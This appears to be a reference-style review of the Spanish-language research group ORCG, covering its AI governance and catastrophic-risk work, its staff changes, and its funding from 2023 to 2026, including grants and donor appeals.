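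In November 2024, Torres, García and Bas asked donors in *Don't Let Other Global Catastrophic Risks Fall Behind* to pay for a simulation in which Argentine decision-makers would practise their response. ORCG's review of the year lists a workshop on the same subject but does not record whether any officials attended.

### Research on AI in the region

Interest in catastrophic risks from AI is weaker in Latin America. According to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey of the field on the Effective Altruism Forum, people there mostly discuss bias, jobs, surveillance and dependence on models built elsewhere. Debate about existential risk is only beginning, and some critics doubt it should be part of the discussion.

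*On the global importance of Latin America in AI governance*, a 2024 ORCG article, gave five reasons why the region might come to matter: it could attract companies that provide computing power, use its diplomatic tradition, see large-scale harms to society emerge, supply technical talent, and pass influential laws. The harms are an odd item, since they would give the region a reason to care about AI but no power over it. The other four could give it influence, though ORCG presented them only as possibilities. Computing power may be the most promising, given the investments in Uruguay, but a country that hosts a data centre does not necessarily know what the centre's customers train there.

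The region's slow progress also tempers hopes for influential laws. In *Progress in the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Latin America*, another 2024 piece, ORCG found that governments tended to match their rules to the level of risk and to borrow from abroad. It found difficulties in putting the risk-based rules into practice and in building institutions strong enough to enforce them.

Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* supports this. Progress was slow in 2024 and early 2025, despite two regional summits and bills in Brazil and Chile, and implementation lagged behind that of developed countries and China. Brookings also saw an advantage in starting late, since governments have no entrenched rules to replace. ORCG's review is now old for such a fast-changing subject. *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez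 and Hurtado, 2026) has more recent figures and draws lessons from Peru and Chile.

*Revisión sistemática de taxonomías de riesgos asociados a la Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) is ORCG's most systematic piece of AI research. It appeared in a Colombian journal but is not specifically about Latin America. Bas, Tinoco, Salinas and Sevilla reviewed 36 classifications of AI risks published since 2010, following PRISMA, a standard procedure for reporting how researchers search for and select studies to review. They used the 36 classifications to build their own classification of threats and the ways they might cause harm. They concluded that researchers should pay more attention to emerging risks, connect present harms with future ones, and study in more detail how AI could lead to a catastrophe.

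The second conclusion is relevant to the debate over existential risk in Latin America, where the two sides often treat present and future harms as competing concerns. But a review of classifications only shows what researchers have chosen to write about, so the number who list a danger doesn't establish how likely or serious it is. The journal received the article in September 2023, so the review also doesn't cover the large amount of work done since then.

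Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) have since published a much broader work, *The AI risk repository*, which collects 1,725 risks from 74 classifications in a database they keep up to date. They note that researchers use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem, which makes counts of how often a risk appears less reliable. For most purposes, a reader would now start with their database.

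ORCG also wrote about "securitization", the process by which politicians come to treat a subject as a security matter that justifies exceptional measures. By December 2024 it had submitted *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, an article about the United States, to the Revista de Estudios Sociales, a journal of the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia. In it, ORCG argued that governments should think in terms of risks and their uncertainties and look for multilateral solutions, because concentrating on threats encourages national competition.

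One country's rhetoric is a narrow basis for a general argument about AI governance, even if that country is the most important one. Analysing how politicians describe AI also cannot show whether their fears are justified. ORCG's own work fits the trend it criticised in some ways. In Spain, it had wanted the military's cyber command to help test AI systems by attacking them, and in an April 2025 appeal to donors, it wrote that AI progress seemed likely to undermine nuclear deterrence and speed up the design of bioweapons. ORCG could reply that these risks are global and require cooperation, but officials who hear such warnings may well draw a more nationalist conclusion.

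### The Code of Practice, supercomputers and the AI Risk Explorer

In Europe, ORCG moved from the text of the AI Act to its application. In 2024, with support from Longview Philanthropy, it joined several of the working groups that helped draft the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. This gave it a formal way to comment on the duties it had campaigned for and brought it into contact with other civil society groups. But taking part is weak evidence of influence, and in its review of the year ORCG did not identify any passage it had proposed or changed.

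Its other European project was about public computing power. The EU and its partners pool supercomputers through the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) analysed these machines and recommended using them for AI applications of broad public benefit, safety research and model evaluation. It also suggested a pilot for a "CERN for AI", a public laboratory modelled on the European particle physics centre. Bas's earlier papers had treated compute as a way to decide which companies to regulate, but here he wanted public bodies to have their own compute, partly so they could examine what companies build.

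The EU has since expanded its computing power for AI. As the think tank interface explains in *AI factories*, the EU is building new supercomputers and upgrading old ones so that researchers, small companies and startups can use them for AI. This only partly matches *Compute for Good*, because the EU mainly wants to make Europe more competitive, while Bas and Acelas put public benefit and safety first. The EU also had plenty of economic reasons to invest, so the expansion is weak evidence of ORCG's influence.

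ORCG also designed the AI Risk Explorer (AIRE) in 2024 and received funding for it from Open Philanthropy. It announced the project without naming a leader or describing what AIRE would publish. Bas is the most likely first leader, since he ran ORCG's AI policy work. At a Cambridge conference the same year, ORCG presented a poster on using forecasts to assess AI risk. This may have been an early version of the idea for AIRE, though ORCG did not connect the two. In its April 2025 appeal, ORCG mentioned only "AI governance projects" with secure funding and did not name AIRE, so it is unclear whether AIRE is still part of ORCG.

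### Plans for 2025 and after

ORCG's other plans for 2025 were mostly about managing risk in general. It had begun a handbook on the OECD's framework for emerging critical risks, which include new pandemics and dangers from advanced AI. By April 2025 it was working with the OECD delegations of Spain, Colombia, Chile and Costa Rica, and proposed to help them with foresight workshops, simulations and strategic plans. This would make AI part of ordinary risk planning, as ORCG had recommended for Latin America. ORCG could also be much more specific with four governments than with 19.

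ORCG also saw a chance to get food catastrophes added to Brazil's national risk plan, and wanted to hold a biosecurity workshop in Mexico. None of this work outside AI had secure funding, and ORCG asked donors whether there was enough interest to continue it.

There is much less to report after that appeal. A book with UNAM was still forthcoming in April 2025. In May 2026, the appeal was still the newest post on Bas's page on the Effective Altruism Forum, where ORCG had announced most of its earlier reports. ORCG may have published elsewhere, particularly on AI, for which it had funding through 2025.

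## Directors, staff and funding from 2024 to December 2026

García replaced Sevilla as director of ORCG by 18 December 2024, when ORCG gave García that title in its review of the year. ORCG does not seem to have announced the change, so its date can only be estimated from the titles people used. Sevilla was still director in May 2024, according to his personal website. Around the beginning of 2023, he had described himself as "interim director", which suggests that he expected someone else to take the post.

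If Sevilla kept his website up to date, the handover took place between May and December 2024. But people often leave old titles on their websites, so García could have taken over months earlier. García's Manifund profile of June 2026 is the latest evidence of who leads ORCG. Nobody appears to have confirmed publicly in the second half of 2026 that he still led it.

### Who ran the daily work

Jorge Torres Celis, the project coordinator hired in 2023, is the person most likely to have run ORCG day to day, probably under both directors. He posted 11 of the 14 items on Bas's page on the Effective Altruism Forum, including all ten from mid-June 2023 to April 2025. A possible funder addressed his questions about the organisation to Torres. This evidence fits Torres's title but doesn't prove that he managed the staff.

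Torres, García and Bas also signed all three general posts about ORCG's work and funding between November 2024 and April 2025, so they were probably in charge by then. Sevilla signed none of these posts.

Bas's forum page lists six authors for the last of these posts, an emergency appeal to donors. Four of them (Torres, Mónica Ulloa, Roberto Tinoco and Bas) had been on the team of seven in March 2023. The other two were García and Michelle Bruno. Bruno may have joined after ORCG advertised for professionals in Spain and Latin America in February 2024.

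| Person | Last known title | Latest sign of involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Juan García | Director | June 2026, Manifund profile |
| Guillem Bas | AI Policy Lead | May 2026, forum profile |
| Jorge Torres Celis | Project coordinator (March 2023) | April 2025, appeal |
| Mónica Ulloa | Policy transfer officer (March 2023) | April 2025, appeal |
| Roberto Tinoco | Science diplomat (March 2023) | April 2025, appeal |
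| Michelle Bruno | Not known | April 2025, appeal |
| Jaime Sevilla | Director | May 2024, personal website |

Claudette Salinas, Daniela Tiznado and Andrea Castillo did not sign the appeal. They may have left, but the appeal didn't necessarily list all staff. Bas's title may also be out of date, since he may not have updated his profile.

### Close to stopping in 2023

ORCG nearly ran out of money in its first year with paid staff. It had sought a further $733,000 for 2023, or about $61,000 a month, but the new team started with three months of funding. Around that time, Sevilla told potential donors that every $10,000 would keep the organisation going for another month.

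In the summer of 2023 ORCG, then still called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, said that its main fundraising efforts had failed and that it was relying on donations from individuals. It asked for $87,000 to cover salaries and running costs from October 2023 to March 2024. Without new money, it would have to pause operations by the end of September.

The new budget was $14,500 a month, less than a quarter of the original, so ORCG was cheap to rescue. If all seven staff were still there, that was only about $2,000 a month each, with nothing left for other costs. ORCG told donors that since March it had published two large reports and ten articles, that it was the only Spanish-speaking organisation producing research on global catastrophic risks, and that its staff were gaining expertise they could hardly have found elsewhere. The number of publications is impressive for so little money, but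 it doesn't show that officials used them. ORCG's main evidence of that was Argentina's invitation to contribute to the country's disaster plan.

ORCG kept operating. It announced a report on infectious diseases in Guatemala on 22 September, about a week before the deadline, and continued work on its proposals for the AI Act in October. In December, ORCG (2023) listed four reports and four academic articles, and journals had accepted three of the articles. It did not say who had funded its work that autumn.

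### The doubt on Manifund

ORCG also sought funding on Manifund, where donors give selected people, called regrantors, a budget to pass on to projects they like. One reader, probably Joel Becker, a regrantor with a background in economics and AI research, liked much of the proposal. He had worked a little with García and found him clear-thinking and resistant to groupthink, and he was impressed by Sevilla's other organisation, Epoch. He thought ORCG's projects were reasonable and could easily imagine them changing policy in the countries concerned.

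He doubted how much such changes would achieve. He asked how much the projects would reduce catastrophic risk if they went extremely well, at the 95th percentile of possible outcomes. Even then, he did not feel that they would address the most important bottlenecks in areas such as AI and biological risk. He wondered whether ORCG might do more good by training junior staff or building a Spanish-speaking community around these problems, and asked what ORCG would look like if it made either its main aim.

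ORCG replied that its most important route was partnership. It would keep working with governments to get global catastrophic risks into national plans, as it had in Argentina, and with research groups such as ALLFED. It added that work in Spanish on such a neglected subject was very likely to be well received, and that it was counting on training its own staff. These are good reasons to expect some effect, but the reader had already granted that the projects might change policy, and a warm reception from officials does not make the resulting fall in risk any larger.

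His objection is strongest for AI in Latin America, because the companies that build the most capable models are based elsewhere. It is weaker for the EU, whose rules apply to foreign companies that sell there, although many better-connected groups were also working on those rules. He did not mention food, the subject on which ORCG had the clearest opening with a government.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and another regrantor, was more favourable. On Manifund he called ORCG's direct work "somewhat valuable" and thought it could do a lot in Spain and Latin America to strengthen effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. He rejected the argument that ORCG fell below the standard for funding, and was thinking of giving it a large part of the roughly $50,000 he had to distribute.

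Both regrantors saw much of the possible value in the people ORCG would train and bring together. That is a reasonable case for a small grant, but it differs from ORCG's usual case, which was about changing laws and national plans.

### Grants for AI

The largest known grants to ORCG came from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. In an undated grant notice, *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Policy Work*, it recommended $110,000 for research on AI policy and for "science diplomacy", or contact between researchers and officials, in the EU and Latin America. The notice uses ORCG's new name, and ORCG was still using its old one in October 2023, so the grant probably dates from the end of that year or later. At the rate ORCG had planned in the summer of 2023, $110,000 would have covered the whole organisation's spending for more than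 seven months.

The other grant was for AIRE. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Risk Explorer* describes the project as a website with curated information on AI risk scenarios, meant to help policymakers and researchers make better decisions. The grant was $212,510 over two years, or about $106,000 a year. That is a little more than half the annual rate implied by the total six-month budget ORCG had hoped for in the second half of 2023 and early 2024.

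The two grants total $322,510. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, also supported ORCG's work on the Code of Practice, but ORCG did not publish the amount. In December 2024, ORCG said its AI work had funding through 2025.

### Two appeals for everything else

The rest of ORCG's programme had no such support. On 11 November 2024, ORCG warned donors that most of its planned work for 2025 on pandemics, food and general risk management would very probably not go ahead without their help. It called the boom in AI safety funding "commendable" but feared the boom would overshadow other dangers. It presented itself as an organisation that neglected none of the critical risks, and offered donors six projects with a price range for each.

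On 30 April 2025, ORCG wrote that it might have to end all its projects outside AI, and that it needed to raise at least $55,000 within a month to decide whether to continue them. It now offered three projects.

| Subject | November 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management in general | Handbook on the OECD's framework for emerging risks: $100,000–150,000 | Direct work with the OECD delegations of four countries: $60,000–250,000 |
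| Food after a loss of sunlight | Report on Brazil: $40,000–60,000; exercise with Argentine officials: $55,000–85,000 | Report and advocacy campaign in Brazil: $50,000–85,000 |
| Pandemics and biosecurity | Study of Mexican hospitals during COVID-19: $25,000–40,000; paper on training needs for the Biological Weapons Convention: $35,000–60,000; report on the North American trade agreement: $25,000–40,000 | Biosecurity workshop in Mexico: $38,000–78,000 |
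| Total | $280,000–435,000 | $148,000–413,000 |

ORCG's projects of April 2025 were closer to action than its earlier ones. In Brazil, for instance, it had first proposed a report on the country's weaknesses and possible solutions. It now wanted to use a report and policy briefs to persuade the government to add a sudden loss of sunlight to its risk register and prepare a response plan. This fits ORCG's theory of change, in which a report is only the start. But ORCG had dropped the exercise in Argentina, where it had made the most progress and where a follow-up might have been most useful.

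The target of $55,000 was too small to save the programme. It would have covered the cheapest version of either the Mexican workshop or the Brazilian campaign, but not both, and it would not have covered even the cheapest version of the work with the OECD delegations. ORCG presented the sum as a test of demand and asked readers who would not give to suggest others who might.

ORCG had also changed its argument. In November it had described AI as the popular cause that drew money away from other causes, but in April it argued that those causes mattered more because of AI, since rapid AI progress could make wars, engineered diseases and cyberattacks more likely. The new argument has some merit as a reason for preparing food supplies, because a country that can feed itself through a nuclear winter is better off whatever caused the war. ORCG was probably also trying to reach donors who by then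 cared mostly about AI.

Nobody commented under the appeal on the forum, and ORCG does not seem to have announced how much it raised. In November it promised donors "the highest standards of transparency and accountability", but it did not state its total income or spending in either appeal or in its review of 2024, so donors would have found it hard to judge how serious the shortage was.

### What the leaders could keep running

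Open Philanthropy had made both grants for particular AI work, including a website on AI risk, so ORCG's leaders could not simply move the money to food projects such as a study of Brazilian agriculture. The work with the four OECD delegations also touched on AI, so some overlap was possible, but ORCG listed that work among the projects that needed new donors.

By April 2025 García directed an organisation that might have to abandon his specialty, food supply after catastrophes. Bas, the former intern, led the AI work, which had secure funding. Torres, Ulloa and Tinoco had all helped write the AI report on Spain, so they might have been able to move to AI work if the other projects ended, but ORCG did not say whether its AI grants could pay for them.

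In March 2023, ORCG had money for its work on food but still needed donations for its work on AI regulation. Two years later, AI was the only subject it could be sure of continuing. The available grants explain this shift better than any change in the views of García or his colleagues, who argued in two appeals that the other risks were still important.

### Whether ORCG is still active

ORCG probably still exists, but there is little evidence from 2026. García and Bas still listed their posts there in the middle of the year, and its website was online in July. Neither fact shows that ORCG was still producing work, and the ORCG article on the AI Act available on the website dates from early 2024.

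The AIRE grant is better evidence that ORCG, or at least its AI team, kept going after the emergency appeal. ORCG had secured the money by December 2024, and it was meant to last two years. Unless the project started late or Open Philanthropy extended its support, the money will run out around the end of 2026, and ORCG will then need new funding for its AI work too.
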